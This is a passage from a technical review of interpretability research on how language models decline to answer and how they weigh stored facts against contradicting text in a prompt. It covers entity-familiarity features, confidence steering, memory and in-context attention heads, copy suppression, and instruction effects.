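Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector about twice as large as the hidden state it was changing, which can take the model far from any state that a real prompt produces. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the same two features affect the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at the values they take on ordinary prompts.

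They first reproduced the original result. Steering increased how often the model declined to answer from 33.0% to 79.0% on 400 questions about unknown entities. They then set the unknown-entity feature, only at the last token of the name, to a high but natural value, near the top 5% of what it reaches without steering. The rate of declining to answer rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). When they set the feature at the same token to the level that the published steering reaches, the rate rose by 12.0 points.

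Che and Li also exchanged values between matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Installing means copying the feature's value from the unknown entity's prompt into the known one's. If Y is the rate of declining, the result is

installed share = [Y(known prompt, unknown entity's value) − Y(known prompt)] / [Y(unknown prompt) − Y(known prompt)].

A share of 1 would mean that the copied value makes the model decline questions about known entities as often as questions about unknown ones. The removal test instead copies the value from known entities to unknown ones, and its share measures how much of the difference in how often the model declines disappears. The researchers repeated both tests with a general familiarity direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities.

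| What the researchers exchanged | Share installed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B, known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, familiarity direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, familiarity direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Out of 148 pairs, Gemma declined 41 more times on the unknown entities than on the known ones, so a share of 0.12 is a net change of about five answers. None of the four results for single features differed reliably from zero. A set of features for subject-verb agreement scored about 0.95 on both measures in another model, so a flaw in the test does not explain the weak results.

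The familiarity directions affect declining more than the published features do. In Llama, copying in a natural value produced nearly the full difference in declining. Removing the direction had almost no effect, which suggests that the model carries the same information elsewhere or that later layers make up for the loss. In Gemma, removing the direction had more effect than copying in a value. Che and Li point out that an edit at one token may understate how much a model uses a signal spread over several tokens and layers. The same limit applies to their negative results on the published features, and it may explain why removing the unknown-entity direction from all the weights had a large effect. Their audit therefore leaves open whether familiarity affects declining, but it gives good reason to doubt that the two published features account for most of the effect.

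Another of their tests examined recall more directly. Gemma answered questions about 500 entities 11.2 percentage points more accurately when the prompt used a common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the prompt with the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the value of the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The hidden state at the name therefore contains what the model needs for recall, but this feature does not supply it.

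Che and Li cite two other audits with similar findings. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects invented entities can differ from the one that produces refusals. Vicentino found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

### Confidence and the choice to decline

A model may recognize a name but be unable to answer the question about it. Kumaran's abstention study avoids this problem by measuring confidence in a particular answer. Its multiple-choice questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer and got 63.7% right. In the second, it could decline and was told that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. It declined 56.6% of the time. In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, and in the fourth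 they varied the confidence threshold in the instructions from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence from the first phase was about 77%. A ten-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points. But confidence left much of the variation in declining unexplained, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose only to 69.1%.

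In the fourth phase, models followed the instructed confidence threshold only loosely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was about 46%.

To find the steering direction, the researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a wide margin over the option to decline, and 25 with a narrow margin, and computed the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. They added this direction at no more than about 6% of the size of the hidden state, far less than in the experiments on entity features, so the objection about unnatural strength applies less here. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, and steering moved that rate substantially in both directions, up to 66.5% and down to 7.0%.

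The table gives the parts of the mediation analysis as changes in the log odds of declining for each unit of steering strength.

| Path | Effect | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Changed policy | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Remaining direct effect | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total, estimated separately | −0.82 | 100% |

The first two shares add up to 93.3% of the total effect, and the remaining direct effect is another 39%. The three parts therefore sum to −1.09, a third more than the total. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the logistic model. The parts would sum exactly to the total in an ordinary linear regression, but in a logistic regression, adding predictors that explain the outcome tends to enlarge the other coefficients, so the remainder and the total are not on the same scale. Dividing each part by the sum of the three gives shares of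 about 50%, 20% and 29%. Shifted confidence is the largest part under either calculation, but the method does not support percentages as precise as the published ones.

The overlap between the confidence mediator and the outcome is a deeper problem, and a little algebra shows how close it is. Let m be the probability of the best real option minus the probability of the option to decline. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it declined exactly when m was below zero. The mediator is

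M₁ = m(with steering) − m(without steering).

For any question, the unsteered margin and M₁ together determine whether the steered model declines. Gemma's average baseline probabilities were 0.37 for the best real option and 0.25 for declining, a margin of 0.12. On a question with that margin, the model declines only if steering lowers the margin by more than 0.12. The analysis therefore mostly shows that steering changed Gemma's choice by changing the options' scores, which any successful steering of a multiple-choice answer must do.

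Removing the option to decline from the mediator would not fully solve this, because the probabilities sum to one. When declining becomes less probable, the real options become more probable even if the model's assessment of them has not changed. The policy mediator has a similar weakness, since the researchers computed it from curves fitted to the rates of declining under steering. A cleaner test would apply the same steering to the four-option version of the question and check whether confidence in the chosen answer still rises. If it does not, the steering direction is probably a direction for declining.

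The steering shows that something in Gemma's hidden states controls how often it declines, and the first two phases show that confidence in an answer predicts declining. It is less clear how Gemma's signal relates to knowledge. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. The hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had processed the options, also contained almost no information about the model's output confidence or stated confidence. This is partly expected, because confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends on the alternatives, but it makes Gemma's signal very different from an estimate that the model forms as soon as it processes the name "Poland".

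### Stated confidence forms after the answer

The clearest evidence for an estimate separate from the answer comes from the companion study. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a general-knowledge question, its earlier answer and a request to rate its confidence. The model might assess the answer only at the end of the request, when it has to produce a rating, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later.

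The hidden state at the line break right after the answer can distinguish these possibilities, because the request for a rating comes later in the prompt and cannot affect it. Steering at the line break changed the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the end of the request had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

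To check that the line break holds more than the content of the answer, the researchers moved its hidden state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Exchanges between questions with equal confidence controlled for general disruption. In a shorter version of the prompt, the researchers also blocked attention between chosen tokens. Blocking the final token's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, while blocking its attention to the question or the answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition. All these interventions kept the hidden states within the range of natural variation, an advantage over the entity steering.

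The researchers then compared the hidden state with the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which measure how much probability the model gave each token as it produced the answer. Six measures based on log-probability together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38.0%. Another comparison in the same paper gives about 75% for that position, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both figures are far above 10%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how probable the answer was.

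This estimate may form too late to decide between Warsaw and London. Interventions at the last token before the answer had no effect on the ratings. In the Polish prompt, the model chooses its answer at that token, so an evaluation that forms after the answer can't influence the choice. Steering at the token before the answer did, however, change how often Gemma declined. The two studies used different questions, but their results suggest at least two signals, one that affects stated confidence and another that affects whether the model declines.

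A model might store an assessment it makes after answering and use it when a contradicting source appears later in the conversation. This could help explain why popularity mattered more in Jeripity Venkata's study once most models had stated their own answers. However, quoting GPT-5.5's earlier answer in a single message did not have this effect. Gemma assessed an answer that the researchers had placed in its prompt, so a quoted answer might be expected to lead to an assessment too. Stored confidence may contribute to the effect of an earlier turn, but it does not fully explain it.

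### Signals that do not lead to declining

Even a very clear signal can have almost no influence on what a model does. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each kind. A probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Yet the models declined to answer only twice and hedged once in 2,520 responses to questions about the athletes, two thirds of which were about people who were obscure or did not exist.

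The signal also predicted accuracy poorly. It was already near its maximum in the smallest model, which was not consistently correct about any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model was consistently correct about 19. The probe was much worse at separating correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes than at separating famous names from invented ones.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes distinguished real names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.934 in four models, but warns that a model may register that an entity exists while knowing no usable facts about it. A simpler measure, based on how widely activity spreads across the network, reached only 0.746 in the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model. Measures of this kind had reached at least 0.95 in Brzezinka's comparison of famous and invented names. The score was probably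 lower here because the model processes obscure real names much like invented ones. Brzezinka could separate famous names from obscure real ones as easily as from invented ones, so the signal seems to track fame more than existence.

Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar gap on questions that have no knowable answer. A probe on its hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions in the public SelfAware collection with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, where guessing gives 50%. But the model declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals bore little relation to whether a question was answerable.

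But the probe may have detected phrasing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that word counts alone separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94. Some signal remained after the paper's checks for wording, but it was unresolved whether models represent this kind of ignorance separately, because the apparent separation disappeared in some models when the analysis changed. Many of the unanswerable questions ask for opinions or predictions, which nobody could look up. A model can recognise such a question without any estimate of how well it knows a fact about Poland.

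A probe can also err in the opposite way, by detecting the model's decision instead of its knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), predictions of whether a small model would refuse or invent an answer were 7.4 percentage points better when based on hidden states than when based on the prompt's wording. In predicting whether an answer was correct, hidden states improved on the best comparison by about 3 points or less, which was within the noise. A model's late hidden states produce its decision to refuse, so they have to contain that decision, but they don't have to contain any judgement of whether an answer is true.

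A defender of the view can reply that the models have an estimate but a very low threshold for answering. If T in the formula for declining is low enough, a model rarely declines, whatever its confidence. Kumaran's abstention study gives this some support. The four models' rates of declining ranged from 27% to 82%. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined less than 5% of the time until the instructed threshold reached 80%. Of the 20 paraphrases the researchers tried, 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. Gemma could act on the instruction, but whether it did depended on the wording.

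The same study tested Llama 3.1 70B but dropped it because it declined only 4% of the time. This was reasonable because the analysis needed enough refusals to study, but the conclusion about confidence therefore comes only from models that decline fairly often. In models that rarely decline, a low confidence threshold for answering produces nearly the same result as a confidence signal with no connection to behaviour. Checking whether the rare refusals fall on the least familiar entities could distinguish the two, but Brzezinka's two refusals are far too few for that.

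### From declining to yielding

These experiments test when a model withholds an answer. None of them tests whether the same internal estimate decides when a model takes an answer from the prompt, as this view assumes. For that, the signal would have to reach the components that copy "London", or change how much their output affects the answer, and these studies measured neither. A chat model with a low estimate might also respond to a doubtful passage by saying that it is unsure, which neither accepts the passage nor resists it.

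The best argument for the missing step is that training could have linked low familiarity to reliance on the prompt before developers linked it to refusals. Ferrando's features came from a base model, which had not yet learned to refuse questions, so the familiarity signal presumably had some earlier use in predicting text. When a document mentions an unfamiliar person, the facts about that person are usually in the document, so a model that copied more from the text in such cases would predict the next word better. This argument is plausible, but it shows only that the link would be useful. Even without this link, a model that recalls nothing about an unfamiliar person would copy from the document, because no stored answer competes with the text.

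Some of the behaviour is also hard to explain by an estimate attached to the stored fact. Yu and colleagues found greater resistance to Beijing than to Palikir, which such an estimate cannot account for. It also does not easily explain why Qwen3-14B resisted so much more often when the question opened differently. If the wording moved the threshold, then the threshold explains most of the result and the estimate explains very little.

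A direct test would be to steer a familiarity direction, at natural strength, in a prompt that contains the false sentence. If lowering familiarity makes the model decline to answer, the signal mainly controls refusals. If the model instead answers London more often but can still recall Warsaw, the signal affects how much the model relies on the text.

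## The view that stored and supplied answers compete directly

A model may be able to hold on to well-known facts without estimating how well it knows them. If a prompt falsely says that the capital of Poland is London, recalling the fact raises the logit of Warsaw, copying from the prompt raises the logit of London, and the model usually gives the answer with the larger logit. On this view, a fact that appeared often in training resists contradiction because recall gives it a larger logit.

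If only the two answers matter, then

P(yield) = σ(z(London) − z(Warsaw)).

Suppose recall gives Warsaw a logit of 8 and copying gives London a logit of 10. London leads by 2, so the model answers London with probability σ(2), or 88%. Now suppose that more training on Poland raises Warsaw's logit to 11. London's logit is now 1 lower than Warsaw's, and the probability of answering London falls to 27%. Copying is equally strong in both cases, and the calculation has no term for how sure the model is.

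An internal estimate can produce the same numbers. In the threshold formula, P(yield) = σ((T − k)/τ), if τ is 1 and T exceeds k by 2, the model yields 88% of the time. Raising k by 3 lowers this to 27%. An internal estimate can also produce a whole gradient, such as the one Jeripity Venkata found for page views. Greater popularity may raise Warsaw's logit relative to London's, or it may raise k/τ, so we cannot tell from a popularity gradient alone which view is correct.

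The competition view claims that recall and copying work separately, so a false sentence naming London as Poland's capital adds the same amount to London's logit however well the model knows the correct answer. This goes beyond saying that the model compares logits at its final step, which every language model does. If some component weakened copying for well-known facts, the model would instead be using information about its own knowledge.

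*Where Knowledge Collides* comes to a similar view of contradictions within the training data. It searched 1,000 examples for attention heads that handle such conflicts in general. Changing even the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the examples had only a modest effect. The paper concludes that separate circuits retrieve the conflicting facts and that the most strongly activated circuit determines the answer. This supports the competition view only by analogy, because both facts come from the training data.

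Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, give a mathematical version for text that contradicts memory. They describe a transformer with two layers and one head in each. It can recall a fact about a subject, and it can also copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The head in the second layer does both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model gives the stored answer if

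exp(C₂)C₄ > exp(C₁)C₃.

Here C₂ is the head's attention score for the subject, and C₄ is how strongly it then raises the stored answer. C₁ and C₃ are the same two quantities for the copied word. If the subject's attention score is 1 higher than the copied word's, copying wins only if C₃ is more than 2.7 times as large as C₄. Li and colleagues also show that ordinary training can produce such a head, though their proof assumes simplified attention and word vectors that do not overlap. The model shows that a conflict can arise and be settled without any measure of confidence, but it cannot show that large models settle conflicts this way.

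### Memory heads and in-context heads

Yu and colleagues calculated how far each head in Pythia-1.4b pushed the output towards the stored or the supplied city. They used 200 prompts, spread evenly over the ten frequency groups. The model had given the stored city on half of them and the supplied city on the other half. They called the heads that consistently pushed towards the stored city memory heads, and those that pushed towards the supplied city in-context heads.

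They then multiplied a head's output by a number α. A value of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 switches it off, and a negative value reverses its contribution. The most effective change, setting α to −0.7 for one memory head in layer 15, raised yielding from 26% to 86.2% across all the capitals prompts and cut resisting from 43% to 4%. Strengthening an in-context head raised yielding by only 12 percentage points.

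Making the model resist the supplied text was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of stored answers only to about 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in its subtitle, "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall". Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough to strengthen recall if feed-forward layers hold much of the knowledge.

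The large effect of reversing the memory head is less direct evidence than it seems that the stored and supplied cities compete. Reversing a head does more than remove it, so the result does not show how much the model normally relies on that head. The reversal also changed how the model phrased its replies. The number that began by repeating the form of the false sentence, "The capital of [country] is", rose from 7,961 to 57,440 out of 62,992, and 92% of those 57,440 went on to name the supplied city. The model may have copied the city because it was copying the whole sentence.

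Many of the new supplied answers did not replace stored ones. The share of replies giving the supplied answer rose by 60 points, but the share giving the stored answer fell by only 39. The other 21 points came from replies that had originally named neither city. Nearly a third of the original replies had named neither, mostly because the model just repeated the country's name.

After the researchers reversed the memory head, the model gave the supplied answer about equally often for rare and common countries. The head may carry the knowledge that protects answers about common countries, but with only 4% of stored answers left, there was little room for any difference to appear. When the researchers strengthened the in-context head instead, the frequency effects remained. Adding a fixed amount to London's logit would explain this, because it leaves the differences between countries unchanged.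 It would not explain why strengthening the head had so little effect when the supplied city was itself a common one.

The memory head is also specialised. Its weights mainly promote words connected with places, and the same rescaling failed on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact. It lowered the shares of both stored and supplied answers there and produced more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues found another head, in layer 11, that had a similar effect on capitals but no clear link to geography. The layer-15 head is therefore better described as one of several that help with places than as a head that controls memory in general.

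### Lowering the score of the supplied word

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested a wider range of facts. They built 10,000 prompts from the CounterFact dataset for each of two models. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, an early model, gave the supplied answer 96% of the time. Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer more often, in about 30% of cases.

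In GPT-2's early layers, the logit lens showed the stored answer most clearly at the subject, "iPhone", and the supplied answer at its own token, "Google". Attention heads later moved both to the last token, where their logits rose from below 1 to about 15. The supplied answer's logit was higher after the fifth layer. Fouilhé and colleagues found similar timing in newer models. In every family they tested, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This late separation fits the competition view, but the logit lens shows only word scores and would miss an early estimate encoded in some other form.

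Several of GPT-2's heads raised the logit of the supplied answer. Two heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, made up about 70% of the total contribution in the other direction. They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by attending to "iPhone" and raising the logit of Apple. They contributed less to Apple's logit than the average in their layers.

In the Polish example, London would fall from 10 to 7 while Warsaw stays at 8. The probability of yielding would drop from 88% to 27%, as it did when Warsaw rose to 11. A model can therefore return to its stored answer without recalling it more strongly.

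Ortu and colleagues confirmed that the two heads matter by changing them. Switching both off cut GPT-2's share of stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the supplied word by five raised that share to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

Both models also resisted the supplied word more when its meaning was similar to that of the stored word. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer almost 45% of the time. Direct competition may explain this, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar output vectors, so a head that copies one may also raise the other's score. Ortu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

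### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already studied GPT-2's head 7 in layer 10 on ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression.

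The researchers first checked the head's weights. For about 85% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token's logit was among the ten that fell most. For about 96%, when earlier layers predicted a token, the head attended to that token more than to any other. They then removed everything the head does except these two behaviours, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

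So the head's main role is to reduce GPT-2's tendency to repeat words too readily, whether or not the text is false. This improves the calibration of the model's probabilities. The head helps the stored answer in Ortu's prompts because the supplied answer there is a word the model is about to copy.

Copy suppression is also one reason ablation can understate a component's importance. If a researcher switches off a head that copies London, the layers before the suppressing head predict London less strongly, so the suppressing head lowers that prediction less. McDougall and colleagues measured this in a task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name. After they removed three copying heads, later heads made up for part of the loss, and the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of that recovery.

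### Which results held up in 2025

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) both reproduced the main findings of these experiments in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. The papers come from two University of Amsterdam groups with a co-author in common. Campregher and colleagues also applied multipliers of up to ten to random heads in the same layers of GPT-2. The model mostly kept giving the supplied answer, so the effect depends on which heads are changed.

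They then tested whether these heads suppress only false answers or any copied word. They replaced each false statement in the prompt with the true one, so that the statement that Apple developed the iPhone came before the question. Strengthening the heads steadily lowered the share of correct answers, which should not have happened if they opposed only falsehoods. GPT-2's share fell below 90% with a multiplier of five and below 70% with ten. Pythia-6.9B's also fell below 70% with a multiplier of ten, and most of its other replies began with "the" or "also". This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general.

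The re-examinations also found that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could give the "stored" answer by copying it from the prompt. With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the correct answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the correct answer nor the supplied one. Much of GPT-2's apparent return to memory was therefore probably copying too. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where fewer prompts contained the correct answer.

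Dotsinski and colleagues found that many of the prompts involved no conflict. Without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. They repeated the experiment using only facts that each model knew. The table compares the percentage of replies that gave the stored answer.

| Model and prompts | No change to heads | Heads changed |
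|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original prompts | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-2, known facts only | 5 | 45 |
| GPT-2, known facts asked as questions | 50 | 64 |
| Pythia-6.9B, original prompts | 30 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B, answer not in the subject's name | about 30 | about 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, known facts only | 15 | 22 |

Removing the unknown facts hardly changed the result for GPT-2, but changing the form of the prompt had a much larger effect. In the original form, the model only has to finish a sentence it has just seen. When Dotsinski and colleagues instead asked "What company developed iPhone?" after the false statement, GPT-2 gave the stored answer half the time without any change to its attention heads. Campregher and colleagues found the same tendency when they varied the wording of the two sentences. GPT-2 gave the stored answer on at most 412 of 10,000 prompts when both sentences had the same form, and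 on between 259 and 2,186 when the forms differed. This is compatible with the competition view, because repeated wording strengthens copying without affecting what the model knows.

Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, fits this view less easily. Only one head stood out for favouring the supplied answer, while several heads favoured the stored one. Switching off the head that favoured the supplied answer, or strengthening two of the others, had only a mild effect. About half of the final logits for both answers appeared in the last layer. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether the larger model spreads the competition over more components or whether the logit lens fails to reveal the important ones.

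The question's topic also affected which heads took part. In Pythia-6.9B, one head in layer 24 favoured the supplied answer when the answer was a place and the stored answer when it was a language. The two effects nearly cancelled out over the whole dataset, so an average would have made the head look unimportant.

### Heads that change roles

Li and colleagues found that heads can also change roles when the fact stays the same but the contradicting text becomes longer. They gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model, a false capital in either a single sentence or a coherent passage, and switched off heads one at a time. For the single sentence, they list four heads that each raised the probability of the supplied city by 0.11 to 0.18 when switched off. For the passage, switching off two of these heads lowered it, by 0.17 and 0.13.

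The paper calls the four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the supplied answer would normally be called a memory head. The labels may be swapped, but the reversal is clear either way.

The effect of removing whole layers depended on the prompt in the same way. Removing almost any component made the stored answer less likely when the prompt had no false text, but more likely when it had a coherent passage. Only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block raised the stored answer's probability on all three kinds of prompt when they were removed.

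In their two-layer transformer, the second-layer head can change roles depending on what the first layer passes to it. The first-layer head marks each word with the word before it, and the second-layer head uses this mark to find the word to copy. If a researcher removes the first head, the second can no longer find that word, but it can still attend to the subject and recall the fact.

Because of this dependence, the effects of changing several heads may not simply add together. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised the probability of Gemma-2b's stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12 under a coherent passage. Switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues therefore designed a method that runs the model twice. It records the outputs of selected heads in an undisturbed first run, then adds scaled copies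 of them in the second. The table gives the average percentage of correct stored answers over six kinds of fact.

| Gemma-2b | No false text | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Heads changed in a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Heads changed using two runs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

When given the passage, the model almost never gave its stored answer, but changing a few heads made it give that answer nearly as often as it did without the passage. The model evidently could still recall the fact. This fits the claim that copying outscores recall without erasing it, although the method might also work by stopping the model from using the passage. The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals, and the same heads worked for questions about athletes, authors and companies. Some heads are therefore much more general than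 the memory head in Pythia-1.4b.

Dividing heads into two fixed groups, one favouring memory and the other context, still works reasonably well when the prompt contains a single false sentence. An earlier method called PH3 does this and removes the unwanted heads. On such prompts, it brought Llama 2 7B's accuracy to 82.0%, almost the same as the 82.5% from the two-run method. With coherent passages, it reached only 54.5%, against 83.0% for the two-run method. Researchers can still add up what favours each answer on a given prompt, but they cannot assume that the same heads will favour the same source when the text changes.

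### What controls the suppression

The competition view has a difficulty with copy suppression, because something must determine how strongly a head suppresses London. Let c be what copying adds to London's logit, s what suppression takes away, and r what recall adds to Warsaw's. If nothing else separates the two answers, then

ln [P(yield) / P(resist)] = c − s − r.

A well-known fact has a large r. If c and s do not depend on how well the model knows the fact, the competition view is right as it stands. But if s also rises with knowledge, part of the model's resistance comes from a signal about what it knows, which is close to the other view. The model's behaviour shows only the total, so a fall in yielding from 88% to 27%, which requires a change of 3 in the log odds, could come entirely from r or half from r and half from s.

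McDougall and colleagues' account favours the view that suppression does not depend on knowledge. The head suppresses London according to how strongly earlier layers predict it. If knowing the fact well makes those layers predict Warsaw more strongly and London less, suppression should be weaker for well-known facts, which would work against the popularity gradient. But the researchers studied only one head closely, and they say they do not explain precisely when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is in different contexts.

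Their account might help explain why models resist more when the false capital is a common city such as Beijing. If earlier layers copy common names more readily, the head should suppress those names more. But this would increase resistance only if suppression grew faster than the copying that triggers it, and none of these studies measured whether it does.

The test with true statements shows that the heads suppress a copied word even when it agrees with what the model knows, but it doesn't show whether they suppress true and false words equally. With a multiplier of five, GPT-2's copying of false answers fell from 96% to roughly half, while its copying of true answers fell only to just below 90%. The heads may have attended less to the true words. But equal suppression could also produce this difference, because recall and copying both support a true answer, so it starts with a larger lead.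 Researchers could test these explanations by comparing how much the unmodified heads attend to the supplied word in true and false statements, and for famous and obscure facts.

If that attention did increase with knowledge, the two views would start to overlap. The link could simply be an attention head that suppresses London more when earlier layers strongly predict Warsaw. Entropy neurons, which adjust how spread out the output probabilities are, might respond to Warsaw's logit in a similar way. That logit would then compete with London's and also serve as a measure of the model's confidence.

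## The view that instructions and framing decide

On the third view, when a text contradicts what a model knows, the model infers from the task and the wording of the prompt which source the answer should come from. For example, if a passage says that the capital of Poland is London, a user who asks what the passage says wants the answer "London", while a user who asks the model to check the passage for errors wants "Warsaw". The passage and the model's stored knowledge are the same in both cases. If the prompt leaves open which source to use, the model falls back on habits from post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. How well the model knows the fact has at most a secondary effect on the answer.

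On this view, the model's general readiness to yield (α in the earlier formula for the log odds of yielding, α − βs) varies so much between prompts that knowledge strength, s, makes little difference. The best argument for this view is that changing the instructions or wording can have large effects while the model's knowledge stays fixed.

### The same false sentence under two instructions

Jeripity Venkata put 100 of the PopQA questions to the same five models twice, with the same false sentence each time. The first instruction was to answer only from the document. The second was to use the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, all five models gave the supplied answer every time. The table shows how often, in percent, they did so under the second.

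| Model | Overall | Least popular | Middle tier | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6 | 55.9 | 39.4 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8 | 76.5 | 72.7 | 39.4 |

The overall rates are higher than the averages of the three tiers. The difference is fully explained if the overall rates exclude replies that gave neither answer and the tier rates include them. In that case, Gemini gave neither answer on 49 of the 100 questions and Claude on 34. Some of these replies may be wrong guesses from memory, because telling a model to use stored knowledge doesn't help if it never learned the fact.

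Gemini's results support the view most clearly, because they show that its usual deference to contradicting text is a default that an instruction can change, not an inability to keep its own answer. In the earlier experiment, it yielded 96% of the time even after stating its own answer. Under the own-knowledge instruction, it gave the supplied answer on only six of the 100 questions.

The 100% rates are weaker evidence, because a model can report what a document states without accepting it as true. The own-knowledge instruction also both named a source and cast doubt on the document, so the study does not show how far yielding would have fallen without the warning.

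Popularity still made a difference under the second instruction. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the difference comes from four questions about the least popular entities, compared with one or none about the most popular. The differences for Llama and DeepSeek were much larger, at 29 and 37 percentage points, though each tier contains only 33 or 34 questions.

### When the task names the source

An instruction does not always determine whether a model follows a contradicting text. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models the same conflicts in five kinds of task. They first found questions to which a model gave the same answer across several phrasings. Then they paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it implausibly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars,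 a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and an implausible one might attribute them to a dance party.

Contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But when they were told to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted what they knew. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower on the implausible passages than on the agreeing ones, so its stored knowledge still affected its answers despite the instruction.

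The opposite task, answering only from memory, was even harder. GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the scores but not the pattern of differences between the kinds of passage.

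GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have followed such an instruction much less reliably than GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. But the two experiments differed in more than the model. Sun and colleagues used whole passages and took their plausible contradictions from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model may change its answer to such a question because the passage is convincing, which is different from giving up a fact as settled as Poland's capital.

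The effect of plausibility also counts against the view that instructions decide whether a model resists contradicting text. The task was the same for plausible and implausible passages, yet GPT-5.2 resisted the implausible ones more than twice as often. A model has to draw on what it already knows to recognise a claim as implausible, so stored knowledge affected the outcome even though the instruction was fixed.

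### Small changes in wording

Most prompts don't name a source, but their wording can still have a large effect. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about a country's capital the same and changed only the words that followed it. The standard version asked a question and ended with "A:" for the answer. The others left a sentence for the model to finish, such as "The capital of Poland is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

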